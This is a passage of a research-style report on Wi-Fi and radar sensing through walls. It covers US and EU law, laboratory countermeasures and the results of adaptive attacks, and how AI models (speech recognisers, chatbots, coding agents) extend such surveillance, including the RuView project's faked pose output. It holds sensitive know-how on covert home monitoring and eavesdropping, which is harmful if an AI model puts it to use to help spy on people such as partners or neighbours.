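A device's position relative to a wall also affects sensing, even when everyone is in the same room. *Wall-Proximity Matters*, a 2026 journal paper by Wang, Ge and Ho, models the signal from a moving person as the sum of a direct path and a path that first bounces off a wall. The two can strengthen or cancel each other. If the wall path carries a quarter as much power as the direct one, the same movement can produce nine times as much power in one arrangement as in another. By changing only the device's position,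 the researchers improved accuracy in counting people who were keeping still by 11.2%. A company that sells to millions of homes can't control where each customer puts the router.

The same paper warns that wall reflections can make a system more sensitive to movement on the other side of the wall. Comcast advises customers who share walls with neighbours to consider a lower sensitivity setting, and Rogers, a Canadian provider, says that devices beside shared walls may cause extra notifications. A home service can therefore detect a neighbour's movement through a wall by accident, though it reports the movement as if it had happened in the customer's home.

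When several people are present, the one-dimensional police radars show only the strongest reflection, and the two-dimensional ones typically handle up to three moving people. Electronic interference was a smaller problem in the 2014 test, though the testers didn't study it systematically. The Xaver radars showed more noise in an office, mainly on the chart that an operator has to interpret, but nearby phones and two-way radios caused no noticeable trouble.

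There is little evidence on how sensing performance changes over time. Xfinity makes customers responsible for testing their sensing areas periodically, and it warns that a device may stop sensing reliably when it goes to sleep or has a weak connection. This suggests that performance doesn't stay constant, but it doesn't show how quickly performance declines.

The need for labelled examples is probably the best explanation for why the home services detect only movement. A household can use a motion detector without training it. To identify people or activities, a system needs labelled recordings, and models trained elsewhere lose much of their accuracy in a new home. Few customers would agree to walk around their homes to provide those recordings.

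### Police searches of homes

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, limits who may operate a through-wall radar. According to Hayes and Ericson's guide, police, firefighters and rescue services may use certified models under a public-safety licence, and researchers can get an experimental licence. But the FCC does not control sales, and some vendors were selling uncertified or imported devices when the guide was published. The FCC's rules don't determine whether police need a warrant.

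The main precedent on warrants is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house and found unusual heat, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and that the agents had needed a warrant. The ruling applies to devices that reveal details of a home that police could otherwise have learned only by entering. The opinion also cites through-wall radar projects then under development, as the lawyer Nathan Wessler pointed out to CBS News.

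In 2001 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before using technology "not in general public use" to see inside a home. New Hampshire Public Radio's *New Tools Let Police See Inside Peoples' Homes* (2015) omits that condition, as summaries of the rule usually do. The rule clearly covered a thermal camera in 2001, and it still covers a $6,000 police radar. Wi-Fi motion sensing is less certain. A prosecutor could argue that anything available on tens of millions of routers is in general public use. A defendant could reply that households sense their own rooms, and that hardly anyone uses Wi-Fi to look into someone else's. The defendant's argument seems closer to the purpose of the ruling, but no court was considering this kind of product in 2001.

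*United States v. Denson* (2014) came closer to settling the matter for radar. Officers in Kansas had a warrant to arrest Steven Denson for a probation violation, which let them enter his home if they had reason to believe he was inside. They used a handheld Doppler radar to check. The federal appeals court in Denver said that using the radar without a search warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions", as quoted in The Week. But it upheld the arrest because the officers had enough other evidence that Denson was at home, according to ABA Journal's *Feds use radar that can detect movement in homes*. The judges did not have to decide whether the scan was lawful.

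In the same year, Hayes and Ericson told police that most states required a warrant for a scan, except in an active emergency such as a hostage situation. That exception covers many of the situations police say they want the radar for.

Police may not need to scan a home if a company already holds the records. *Kyllo* concerns officers who use a device themselves and doesn't cover asking an internet provider for a week of motion history. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of location records held by a phone company, but it called its decision narrow. A judge could extend that reasoning to movement inside a home, which American law usually protects more strongly than movement in the street. Until one does, Comcast's terms give customers little reassurance, because they refer to "any law enforcement investigation" as well as to court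 orders.

### Biometric rules in Europe

European law depends more on whether a system identifies someone than on which sensor it uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. It prohibits using such data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A system like BFId, which recognises people by how their walk alters Wi-Fi signals, would process biometric data if it worked as intended. WiFi Motion probably would not, because it doesn't distinguish one resident from another. Its records could still be ordinary personal data, since they are linked to a customer's account.

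The EU's AI Act adds rules on remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The Act's introductory text lists gait among the features such systems might use. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from doing this in real time in publicly accessible places, except for specified purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban would presumably apply if police used Wi-Fi to recognise protesters as they passed a café. If police analysed recordings afterwards, the Act would require authorisation and other safeguards. The Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so it leaves out some of the agencies most likely to be interested in Wi-Fi sensing.

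LeakyBeam identifies nobody, so the rules on biometric identification don't apply to it. It may not even count as AI under the Act, whose introductory text excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. A law that regulates surveillance by regulating AI won't cover attacks that work without AI, though privacy law could still apply to LeakyBeam.

### Private and covert use

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private people such as stalkers, landlords or suspicious spouses. A private person who operated a through-wall radar in the United States would break the FCC's rules, but those rules concern equipment that transmits. The receivers in the LeakyBeam and BFId experiments only picked up signals that other people's devices were already sending.

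American wiretapping law might fill part of the gap. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed over the interception of data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. That case concerned the contents of communications, such as emails and passwords. But beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a technical message about the radio channel, and a court could decide that it has no "contents" in the legal sense, however much it reveals about the room.

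Biometric and location laws also fit radio sensing poorly. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the country, and it applies to private individuals as well as companies. But its list of biometric identifiers, which includes fingerprints, voiceprints and face geometry, does not include gait. Several states have considered bills on location data in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority* describes one by the Virginia senator Russet Perry that would prohibit the sale of precise geolocation data and had passed the state Senate. A ban on sales could restrict a company that traded in records of who was at home, but it would not affect someone who collected such records for their own use.

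Europe gives a neighbour somewhat more protection. The GDPR exempts purely household activity, but in the *Ryneš* case (2014) the EU's highest court refused such an exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. By the same reasoning, someone who deliberately monitored the flat next door would probably have to comply with the GDPR. The reasoning applies less clearly to a motion sensor that accidentally picks up a neighbour through a shared wall.

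Covert use within a household may be the most common case and the hardest to regulate. The customer who turns on Comcast's WiFi Motion accepts its terms and takes responsibility for using it lawfully, but a partner, lodger or guest may be monitored without agreeing to anything or seeing a camera. An abusive partner could use the notifications to learn when someone at home gets up or moves around. Stalking and harassment laws can cover such monitoring whatever the technology, but they usually require proof of intent, and the person being watched must first discover the monitoring.

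## Do the known countermeasures work?

The law does little to restrain a private listener who only receives signals, so protection has to come mostly from technology. Researchers have built defences that sharply reduce sensing accuracy in the laboratory, usually without slowing the network much. But almost all are prototypes, and they appear less effective when the attacker adapts. Households today are limited to the cruder options of blocking the signal or sending less of it.

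### Blocking the signal

Shielding weakens radio waves before they leave the building. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018), an early study of how an outsider can detect movement from household Wi-Fi signals, discusses limiting signal leakage as a defence. Some buildings, especially those with heat-reflecting glass, already block much of the signal.

How much shielding helps depends on what the listener measures. Shielding gradually degrades channel state information (CSI) measured from outside, but beamforming feedback information (BFI) stays intact until the listener can no longer decode it. In open space, an extra loss of L decibels shortens the distance at which a receiver can decode a message from d to:

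d′ = d / 10^(L/20)

LeakyBeam, the attack that uses this feedback to detect whether anyone is home, worked at 20 m. By this formula, 20 dB of shielding would cut that range to 2 m, which would stop a listener across the street but perhaps not one beside the wall.

Gaps matter more than the quality of the material. Suppose a covering lets through one part in 10,000 of the radio power that hits it (a 40 dB loss) but leaves 1% of the wall bare. The bare patch lets through about one part in 100 of the power reaching the wall, so the loss across the whole wall is only about 20 dB.

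Shielding works against passive listening and against a radar outside the building, whose signal has to cross the shielding twice, but it does nothing against equipment already inside. It also blocks mobile phone signals, including emergency calls. The evidence that shielding works comes from measurements of signal loss in building materials. A test of sensing accuracy in a shielded home would be better evidence.

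### Adding false reflections

Most of the laboratory defences let the signal out but add changes of their own to the radio channel:

H(f, t) = H_room(f) + H_person(f, t) + H_defence(f, t)

- H_room is the sum of the fixed paths.
- H_person is the contribution of a moving person.
- H_defence is a contribution that the defence varies at random.

A listener measures only the total, H, so if H_defence varies about as much and as quickly as H_person, the listener can't easily tell which caused a change. Ordinary data transmission is little affected, because a Wi-Fi receiver measures H again at the start of each packet and corrects for it.

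Jamming, by contrast, drowns out the signal along with the data it carries. Private use of jammers is also illegal under US federal law, and most other countries have similar rules.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built PhyCloak, a relay that adds false reflections. It picks up the Wi-Fi signal, randomly changes the strength, delay and frequency of a copy, the same properties a moving body changes, and immediately sends the copy out.

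In tests in a 5 m by 7 m laboratory, a sensor that distinguished five gestures, such as a push or a pull, was right 93% of the time without PhyCloak and between 20% and 65% of the time with it, depending on which obstacles stood between the devices. Random guessing would score 20%. In separate tests, PhyCloak had no effect when it was too far from the other equipment. PhyCloak raised the network's average data speed because its relay also works as a repeater.

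PhyCloak could also imitate gestures when nobody was making any, and the sensor classified the imitation as the intended gesture 89% of the time. In principle, a similar device could make an empty home appear occupied. But PhyCloak needs a specialised radio that sends and receives on the same frequency at once, and the researchers designed it to counter receivers with a single antenna. The sensor in their tests was also not adjusted to account for PhyCloak.

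*AntiSense*, by Cominelli, Gringoli and Lo Cigno, tested a defence that adds a delayed copy of each Wi-Fi signal. The attacker used a neural network to work out which of eight spots in a laboratory a person was standing in. The network was trained with the defence switched on, so it could learn to allow for the distortion, but its average accuracy still fell from about 90% to below 40% in nearly all the tests. The defence worked about equally well whether the attacker supplied the transmitter or only listened.

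An accuracy just under 40% is still three times the 12.5% that random guessing would give, so the network recovered some information. Cominelli and colleagues consider this accuracy too low to be much use to an attacker. That is reasonable for a single reading, but less so if the attacker can watch for hours. They also warn that an attacker might eventually overcome the simpler of their two distortion patterns.

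According to the paper, AntiSense preserved communication well, but the prototype avoided the hardest engineering problem. A finished product would have to receive a stranger's transmission and relay it within billionths of a second. The prototype instead shared a clock with the transmitter and sent a prepared copy of the signal.

### Distorting the signal at its source

A router could also distort its own signal before sending it, without a separate relay. In earlier work, Cominelli and colleagues found that this hid a person's position even from an attacker with five receivers. It does not protect against an attacker who brings a transmitter, because the router cannot distort that transmitter's signal.

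The distortion can also imitate human movement. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a system that does this by switching between a router's antennas. According to the survey, distorting the transmitted signal can stop live eavesdropping, whereas some other methods only alter data after someone has collected it.

Random distortion is a problem for people who want Wi-Fi sensing, for example to detect a fall. *PrivyWave* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a paper on sensing heartbeats, criticizes existing protections for either blocking every sensor or acting only after data collection. *MIMOCrypt* (2023) proposes encrypting the channel itself and giving approved users a key to undo the distortion. The paper acknowledges that this always affects communication and sensing to some degree for those users too.

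Alghisi, Gringoli and colleagues (2025) found in *For Your Eyes Only* that removing the distortion can almost completely restore accuracy in locating a person, although some patterns are harder to reverse. This benefits approved devices, but it also means that the information is still in the signal, so the protection lasts only until an attacker can remove the distortion too.

Todt and colleagues, who developed the BFId attack that recognises people by their walk, point out that defences of this kind exist only as prototypes on research radios. They expect these defences to reduce bandwidth and conclude that nobody has proposed a promising defence for real-world use.

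### Surfaces that scramble the channel

A reflecting surface can change the channel without transmitting anything. It is a flat panel of small elements, each of which can switch the phase of the wave it reflects. With M elements, the panel contributes:

H_defence(f, t) = Σ rₘ(t) gₘ(f), summed over m = 1 to M

Here gₘ is the path via element m, and rₘ is +1 or −1 depending on the element's setting. *IRShield* (Staat, Mulzer and colleagues, 2021) used a panel of 256 elements beside a Wi-Fi device and changed their settings at random.

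They tested it in an office while a listener outside tried to detect movement from CSI. To make the movement repeatable, they used a motor to turn a metal sheet at 20 points around the room. They compared the original attack with one that adjusted its detector to allow for the defence while still raising no false alarms. The percentages are the share of movement the listener detected in four arrangements of the equipment.

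| Arrangement | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, IRShield on | Adjusted attack, no defence | Adjusted attack, IRShield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0% | 64% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 78% | 0% | 94% | 28% |
| 4 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives only the result for the original attack, a detection rate of 5% or less. The adjusted attack is the fairer test because a determined listener would be unlikely to leave the detector unchanged.

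The 39% also makes the defence look somewhat better than it is. IRShield hid movement almost completely in some parts of the room and hardly at all in others, because a panel that only reflects can't match the strongest disturbances. Someone walking around the room for an evening would probably pass through an exposed part.

In a test that sent 200,000 packets at each speed setting, IRShield barely changed the share that were lost. Its designers expect such panels to be cheap, since manufacturers can print them as ordinary circuit boards, but the prototype covered only the 5 GHz band. They suggest that IRShield would hide breathing and gestures better than walking, because those signals are weaker, but they tested only movement.

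In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025) tested IRShield against an attacker who had a similar panel. The attacker's panel raised the detection rate from 45% to 86% under certain conditions. The attacker regained nearly all of the lost detection ability when the defender's panel was badly positioned, but only part of it when the panel was well positioned. The test was small, with one person walking in circles for about two minutes. But Staat and Paar had helped to design IRShield, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

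Machine learning could make it easier for attackers to adapt to a defence. An attacker who uses hand-written rules has to work out how the defence changes the signal, but one who uses a neural network can retrain it on distorted recordings, as in the AntiSense test. The attacker still needs labelled examples recorded while the defence is running.

### Disguising the feedback

LeakyBeam and BFId both read the feedback that phones and laptops send to the access point. A defence can change what that feedback reveals without changing the rest of the network. Xiao and colleagues, who developed LeakyBeam, also designed such a defence.

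To prompt a report, an access point sends a known test signal, from which the device calculates H = UΣVᴴ and reports V. In the defence, the access point first multiplies the test signal by a random matrix Q, which it keeps secret and changes for every report. Q is unitary, meaning that it mixes the antennas' signals without changing their total power. The device then measures HQ instead of H:

HQ = UΣVᴴQ = UΣ(QᴴV)ᴴ

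The device therefore reports QᴴV. The access point multiplies this by Q and gets V back, since QQᴴ is the identity matrix. A listener without Q receives a matrix that changes randomly with each report, whether or not anyone is in the room.

The defence reduced LeakyBeam's accuracy from 89.7% to about 51%, close to guessing, for all eight models of access point. Phones and laptops need no changes, because they do their usual calculation on a different test signal.

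Xiao and colleagues only simulated the effect on network speed. The access point can't recover V exactly, because the device rounds its report, but in the simulation this error barely changed the speed. At the weakest signal they simulated, the network carried 309.4 megabits per second with the defence and 309.5 without it.

They also give a proof that the disguised report is useless to a listener if the access point chooses Q uniformly at random:

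P(V | disguised V) = P(V)

Seeing the report does not change the listener's best guess about V. This is a strong result, but the proof covers V under ideal conditions, and the experiment used the original LeakyBeam attack. A test against an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a network on disguised reports would show whether a real access point achieves the proven protection. Xiao and colleagues also tested only whether the attacker could tell that someone was home, not who it was.

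Todt and colleagues write that existing defences for CSI can't protect against sensing from BFI. That seems too broad, because LeakyBeam's defence changes the feedback by randomising the same kind of test signal that some CSI defences distort. Their claim that no defence is ready for real-world use is more plausible.

### Encrypting the feedback or adding noise

Encryption would be a simpler solution. Xiao and colleagues say it could effectively eliminate the leak, but every device, including billions of old ones, would need updated software. Encryption would also add work for small devices with little computing power. Wi-Fi already has an option to protect some of its control messages, but many household devices don't support it.

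They also considered sending fake feedback alongside the real messages. If phones and laptops send the fakes, the access point may mistake them for real reports and aim its signal badly. If the access point sends them, a skilled attacker may be able to tell them from the real ones.

*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes adding carefully measured noise to the feedback, within the existing standard. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal. In its basic form, the limit is:

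P(M(V) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(V′) ∈ S)

- M is the process that adds noise and produces the report.
- V and V′ are two possible channels, such as one with a person moving and one without.
- S is any set of possible reports.
- ε is the privacy limit, and a smaller value means stronger protection.

If ε is 0.1, any given report is at most about 11% more likely with one channel than with the other. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows or computes, which a laboratory test can't establish. But ε adds up over repeated reports. At ten reports a second, a listener collects 300 in half a minute, and the simplest accounting gives a combined ε of 30, which offers no practical protection. More sophisticated accounting gives a tighter limit, but protecting continuous feedback still takes much more noise than protecting a single report.

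Noise also makes the access point aim less accurately, because the access point can't remove the noise the way it can undo Q. The paper studies this trade-off only in simulations, including simulations of an attack that tries to estimate a person's speed.

### Sending feedback less often

Todt and colleagues conclude that sending feedback reports less often appears ineffective against identification. They removed reports evenly from their recordings of people walking, retraining the network each time on what was left, and accuracy fell only slightly. Because of the retraining, this result already allows for an attacker who adapts.

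LeakyBeam was more sensitive to the report rate, keeping its accuracy at seven reports a second but beginning to lose some below five. This is likely because breathing is a faint rhythm that takes many readings to detect, whereas a person crossing the signal path shows up clearly in a few. One of the eight access points already prompted only 1.3 reports a second when traffic was light, so makers could probably reduce the rate on others.

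Current access points tend to ask for feedback more often when the channel is changing, so feedback is most frequent when there is movement to detect. Xiao and colleagues found that a moving person raised the rate by more than two reports a second on average.

Limiting ordinary Wi-Fi traffic is even less practical. *Et Tu Alexa?* found that limiting traffic lowered detection when the attacker relied on a single device in the home, but an attacker could compensate. Many devices send more than two packets a second even when idle, which leaves little to cut. A listener can measure CSI from any packet, so the limit has to apply to all packets, which reduces the data the network can carry.

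### What the Wi-Fi standard protects

The IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the Wi-Fi standard, published the sensing amendment, 802.11bf, in September 2025. *Toward Integrated Sensing and Communications in IEEE 802.11bf Wi-Fi Networks* had warned in 2022 that an eavesdropper could easily capture the channel reports and track a user's activity. It also noted that researchers had focused on accuracy and given little attention to security or privacy.

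Todt and colleagues presented BFId in October 2025, in a paper that still describes the amendment as planned. They say the amendment has no privacy protections and urge the standard's makers to consider "adding effective privacy protection, or abandon beamforming entirely". Abandoning beamforming would be drastic, because it helps Wi-Fi maintain its speed at a distance.

Protecting the new sensing reports would not have stopped the LeakyBeam or BFId attacks, because both used ordinary beamforming feedback, which devices have sent since Wi-Fi 5. An amendment affects only equipment that follows it, so older phones and televisions would keep sending readable feedback for years.

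A separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, was still in draft in 2025. It mainly aims to stop outsiders from tracking a device by its address and other identifiers. This could hinder BFId, which has to match each report to the device that sent it, because each device's position gives a different view of the person walking. It would do less against LeakyBeam, since a report from an unknown phone can still show that someone is moving. An amendment would have to encrypt or disguise the feedback itself to close the leak.

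### What a household can use today

Some defences work only against a passive listener, while others also work against someone who brings a transmitter, such as a handheld radar.

| Defence | Against passive listening | Against an attacker's own transmitter | Available to a household now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Yes, if it stops the messages | Yes, from outside | Partly |
| Relay that adds false reflections | Partly | Partly, in tests with Wi-Fi signals | No |
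| Distortion by the router | Yes, in laboratory tests | No | No |
| Scrambling surface | Partly | Not tested | No |
| Disguised feedback | Yes, for feedback only | No | No |
| Encrypted feedback | Yes, for feedback only | No | Not in general |
| Beamforming turned off | Yes, for feedback only | No | On some routers |

The relays worked against an attacker's transmitter, but they may not work against the radars that police use. AntiSense and PhyCloak handled Wi-Fi signals, which occupy far less bandwidth than those radars' signals, and neither was tested against a radar.

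Turning beamforming off should stop the feedback, although an owner would have to check that their router actually stops requesting it. How much speed is lost depends on the strength of the connection. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, a weak connection dropped from 309 to 14 megabits per second without beamforming, while one with a signal 4 dB stronger lost no speed. A real router would probably lose less than the weak connection did, because it could switch to a slower, more robust way of sending data, which the simulations did not allow.

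A household can also connect televisions and desktop computers by cable and switch off their Wi-Fi. This removes the stationary devices that are most useful to a listener, but one remaining phone or smart speaker may be enough to reveal that someone is home. Switching off the whole Wi-Fi network stops the feedback but also disconnects most devices from the internet.

These measures do little to protect someone whose partner or landlord controls the router. The partner or landlord can turn beamforming back on or use the router's own motion sensing, and a defence built into the router protects only against outsiders.

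## What do general-purpose AI models and coding agents add?

Radio engineers built nearly all the systems described so far, usually for one job. General-purpose AI might let other people do similar work, and it could play three roles. A pretrained model can interpret signals too poor for older methods, an AI assistant can help someone build a sensing system, and an AI analyst can combine a sensor's output with other information about the person being sensed.

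Most published tests examine how well AI models interpret radio signals. A speech-recognition model has helped radar recover more of a phone call, but only at very short range. A chatbot that read Wi-Fi signals did worse than conventional methods given labelled examples. There is much less evidence on AI assistants. The best-known example is RuView, an open-source project that attracted tens of thousands of admirers. Its software displayed moving skeletons but could not derive them from live Wi-Fi signals.

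### Recovering speech from radar

During a phone call, the earpiece makes the whole phone vibrate by about 7 thousandths of a millimetre. A radar can detect this because the vibration changes the distance to the phone and so the phase of the echo:

Δφ = 4πΔd / λ

Here Δd is the movement and λ is the wavelength, about 4 mm for the radars in these experiments. The phase changes by little more than one degree. The target is a phone rather than a body, but the phone does not have to transmit anything for the radar to work.

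*mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2024) used these vibrations to transcribe the remote caller's speech. The recovered sound was very poor, with speech at most about three times as powerful as the noise and almost nothing above 1.5 kHz, where many consonants differ most. The researchers therefore adapted Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had trained on ordinary recordings, to sound of this quality.

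Earlier attacks on phone earpieces had recognised only keywords and digits, or had used some of the same sentences in training and testing. The Penn State test used full sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and no speaker or sentence appeared in both training and testing. It scored the transcripts by word accuracy:

word accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the caller spoke. Word accuracy was 44.7% over 1,042 recordings at distances of 25 to 125 cm.

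A later system from the same university did better at close range. Basak and Gowda (2025), in *Wireless-Tap*, report a word accuracy of 59.25% at 50 cm, again with a 10,000-word vocabulary, but only 2% at 300 cm. They describe 300 cm as the attack's range, though a transcript made at that distance would be almost worthless.

The quality of the transcripts also varied, so a reader can't take a score of 45% to mean that 45% of each sentence is reliable. Some transcripts were perfect, but in others "his constancy to her was now rewarded" became "her consciousness of her was now in order". Whisper has learned which words usually follow one another, so it fills in unclear sound with fluent English. As with a neural network that adds furniture based on its training data, the result looks more reliable than the measurement behind it. Someone who reads the transcript instead of listening to the audio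 gets no warning that the sound was garbled.

Basak and colleagues argue that partial transcripts are still a threat, because skilled lip readers use context to follow conversations while identifying only 30 to 40% of words. The argument is fair for a call on a known subject but weaker for names, numbers and addresses, which context rarely supplies.

It is uncertain how much of the gain came from Whisper, because the 2024 study did not test an older recogniser or a human listener on the same recordings. The jump from single keywords to full sentences still suggests Whisper's contribution was large. The baseline for this task is also low. A hidden microphone could pick up the phone's owner, but Basak and colleagues say ordinary microphones cannot pick up the earpiece, so the radar adds the other half of the conversation.

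Loudspeakers are easier targets because they vibrate far more. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also adapts a pretrained speech recogniser and reports recovering intelligible speech from loudspeakers, even through walls.

### Asking a chatbot to read Wi-Fi

In *Wi-Chat*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) directly to general-purpose language models and asked which of four things was happening in the room: walking, falling, breathing or nobody there. The researchers collected 393 five-second recordings in a bedroom, a kitchen and a living room, and kept 118 for testing.

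| Method | What it had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The readings as numbers | 62% |
| GPT-4o | The numbers and four labelled examples | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | A graph of the readings and step-by-step guidance | 90% |
| Neural network | Graphs and 275 labelled recordings | 98% |
| E-eyes, a conventional system | 275 labelled recordings | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so 90% is impressive for a model that nobody had trained on Wi-Fi data. The language model also hadn't seen the people or rooms in the test before. The trained systems probably had, because they were tested on a random split, which is a common flaw.

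But much of the expertise was in the guidance given to the model. For example, it described a fall as one large peak followed by a calm period, and walking as many peaks. A programmer could write those rules as a short conventional program, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. In the test without labelled examples, they compared the model with untrained neural networks, which can only guess. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can follow an expert's description of a graph, but not whether it adds anything to that description.

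The task was also easy because each recording contained a single activity, already cut out from whatever came before and after it. Someone monitoring a home would get a continuous signal in which activities overlap. However, GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might need less guidance.

### Matching signals to descriptions

A language model can also help without seeing the signal. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Fi*, used one to describe activities in terms of what the head, arms, legs and torso do. "Answering the phone" and "combing hair" are unrelated as phrases, but in both an arm moves towards the head. The researchers trained a network to convert Wi-Fi readings into a list of numbers, z, that lies close to the numbers for the matching description, t. To recognise an activity that was not in its training data, the system picks the description closest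 to the reading:

answer = the activity c with the largest value of (z · t_c) / (‖z‖ ‖t_c‖)

The fraction measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Accuracy on activities left out of training averaged 69.58%. Recognising such activities would spare an observer from collecting labelled examples of everything a person might do. It is less clear whether the method would help in a stranger's home, because leaving an activity out of training doesn't test how well the method handles a new room or person.

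*WirelessSenseLLM* (Keya, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe continuous, uncut Wi-Fi recordings. It reports 92% accuracy at recognising actions in a setting it calls zero-shot. That usually means the tested actions were absent from training, but here it means the system had no labelled or separated actions to work from. The 92% is therefore not comparable with the 69.58%.

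The system still needed a camera for training. AI models described video filmed alongside the Wi-Fi recordings, and people checked the descriptions. Video shows much more than Wi-Fi can measure, so a model trained this way may learn to add typical details that the signal doesn't contain. A sentence such as "the person reaches for a cup" sounds like an observation even if the signal captured only an arm moving.

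### RuView

Someone without the training to build a sensing system might ask a coding agent to write one. RuView looks like a test of how well that works. It uses cheap sensor boards, and its developer advertises presence detection, breathing measurement and pose estimation, including through walls. The pose feature is inspired by *DensePose from WiFi*, the study that mapped body surfaces inside a room.

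RuView became very popular on GitHub, the site where its developer publishes the code. In *Marketing vs Reality*, the GitHub user lanceharvie put its total at about 63,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks. RuView comes with instructions for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. That suggests its developer uses such agents but doesn't show how much of the code the agents wrote.

Criticism began in about February 2026, when a reviewer named Deletexiumu described RuView as a scam. According to CNX Software's *RuView project leverages ESP32 nodes for WiFi-based presence detection*, published in March, the reviewer had found that the program used random numbers in place of measurements. The project also had no trained model, training data or evaluation code. Users reported that the skeleton sometimes moved when no sensor was connected, because the software played prepared animations instead.

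CNX Software was less critical, concluding that some claims were probably exaggerated but that the project was not useless. It noted that the critique was itself AI-assisted and might describe an early version, and the one file it checked no longer contained the random numbers. But pose estimation still required users to train their own model, and CNX Software could not find a video of the system working.

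On the project's discussion page, lanceharvie made a similar assessment and pointed out that RuView needs dedicated sensors throughout a building, so the home router supplies little more than radio waves. The user described presence detection and breathing measurement as the mature parts and pose estimation as "experimental at best".

The developer has since conceded much of this in the project's README, the page that introduces the code. By August 2026, RuView's README gave the following account:

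| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Pose from a live sensor | The model places 3.0% of joints correctly, and the running program does not use it |
| Pose on the MM-Fi dataset | 82.69% of joints correct on a random split, about 64% for new people |
| "100% presence" detection | Withdrawn |
| Telling people apart by heartbeat and breathing | Two people could not be separated |

A predicted joint counts as correct if it is within a fifth of a reference body length of its true position. The live model's score comes from 217 samples and is far below the developer's target of 35%. The running program shows a fixed skeleton in the middle of the screen, with a confidence of zero, instead of the model's output.

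The developer withdrew the presence figure because the test recording contained only one kind of example, so a detector that always gave the same answer could score 100%. Replacing it with 82.3% was more candid, but the new figure measures how often the model judges two readings taken close together in time to be more alike than two taken further apart, which random guessing would get right half the time. It does not measure how often the system would miss a person or report one in an empty room.

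The 82.69% for pose is a more meaningful result, but it comes from a random split, where the same people can appear in both the training and test data. It also comes from other researchers' recordings, made with better equipment than RuView's sensors. The score for new people is more useful. It is about 64%, rising to 72.2% after half a minute of calibration in the room.

Neither CNX Software nor lanceharvie measured RuView's accuracy. A few hours of recordings in rooms known to be occupied or empty would be more informative than the arguments over its code.

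### Why working-looking code is weak evidence

Failures are harder to notice in a through-wall sensing program than in most software. Anyone can check a calculator's answers, but a sensing program can receive real signals, draw graphs and animate a skeleton while its output has nothing to do with the person behind the wall, and the user can't see through the wall to find out.

In one RuView demonstration, a skeleton follows a person's movements, but the pose comes from a webcam. The project also includes an automated "proof" that feeds a reference signal through the program and checks that the output matches a stored result. This shows that the program gives the same answer every time, but not that the answer is correct.

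Bayes' rule shows how little a convincing display is worth. Suppose one in five AI-written sensing projects really works, that 95% of the working ones look convincing, and that 80% of the others do too. After seeing a convincing display, the probability that a project works is:

P(works | convincing) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

The display has raised the probability from 20% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but coding agents plausibly do make a display weaker evidence, because they have made a polished interface easy to produce. Stars are no better evidence, since people can award them without running the code.

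Even if all of RuView worked, it would not show that AI gave its developer any uplift, because there is no record of what the developer could have built without AI. Some of its functions also have a conventional baseline, because Espressif, which makes the sensor boards' chips, demonstrated a simpler system of this kind in 2022, according to CNX Software.

RuView's failures are equally poor evidence that agents can't help. According to RuView's README, a single-antenna sensor doesn't capture enough spatial detail for fine pose estimation. If that is right, an expert with the same equipment would have struggled too. The project is also the work of one developer, who began it by early 2026, when agents were weaker. A more careful developer might have used agents to test each claim before publishing it.

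### How good agents are at machine-learning research

Agents have improved a good deal since RuView's critics first read its code. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study did not measure the gain over working without AI, because both groups used a model.

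Writing code is only part of building a sensing system. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. There were eight machine-learning tasks, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. The main measure was:

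compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best expert on each task, though the size of the lead is uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

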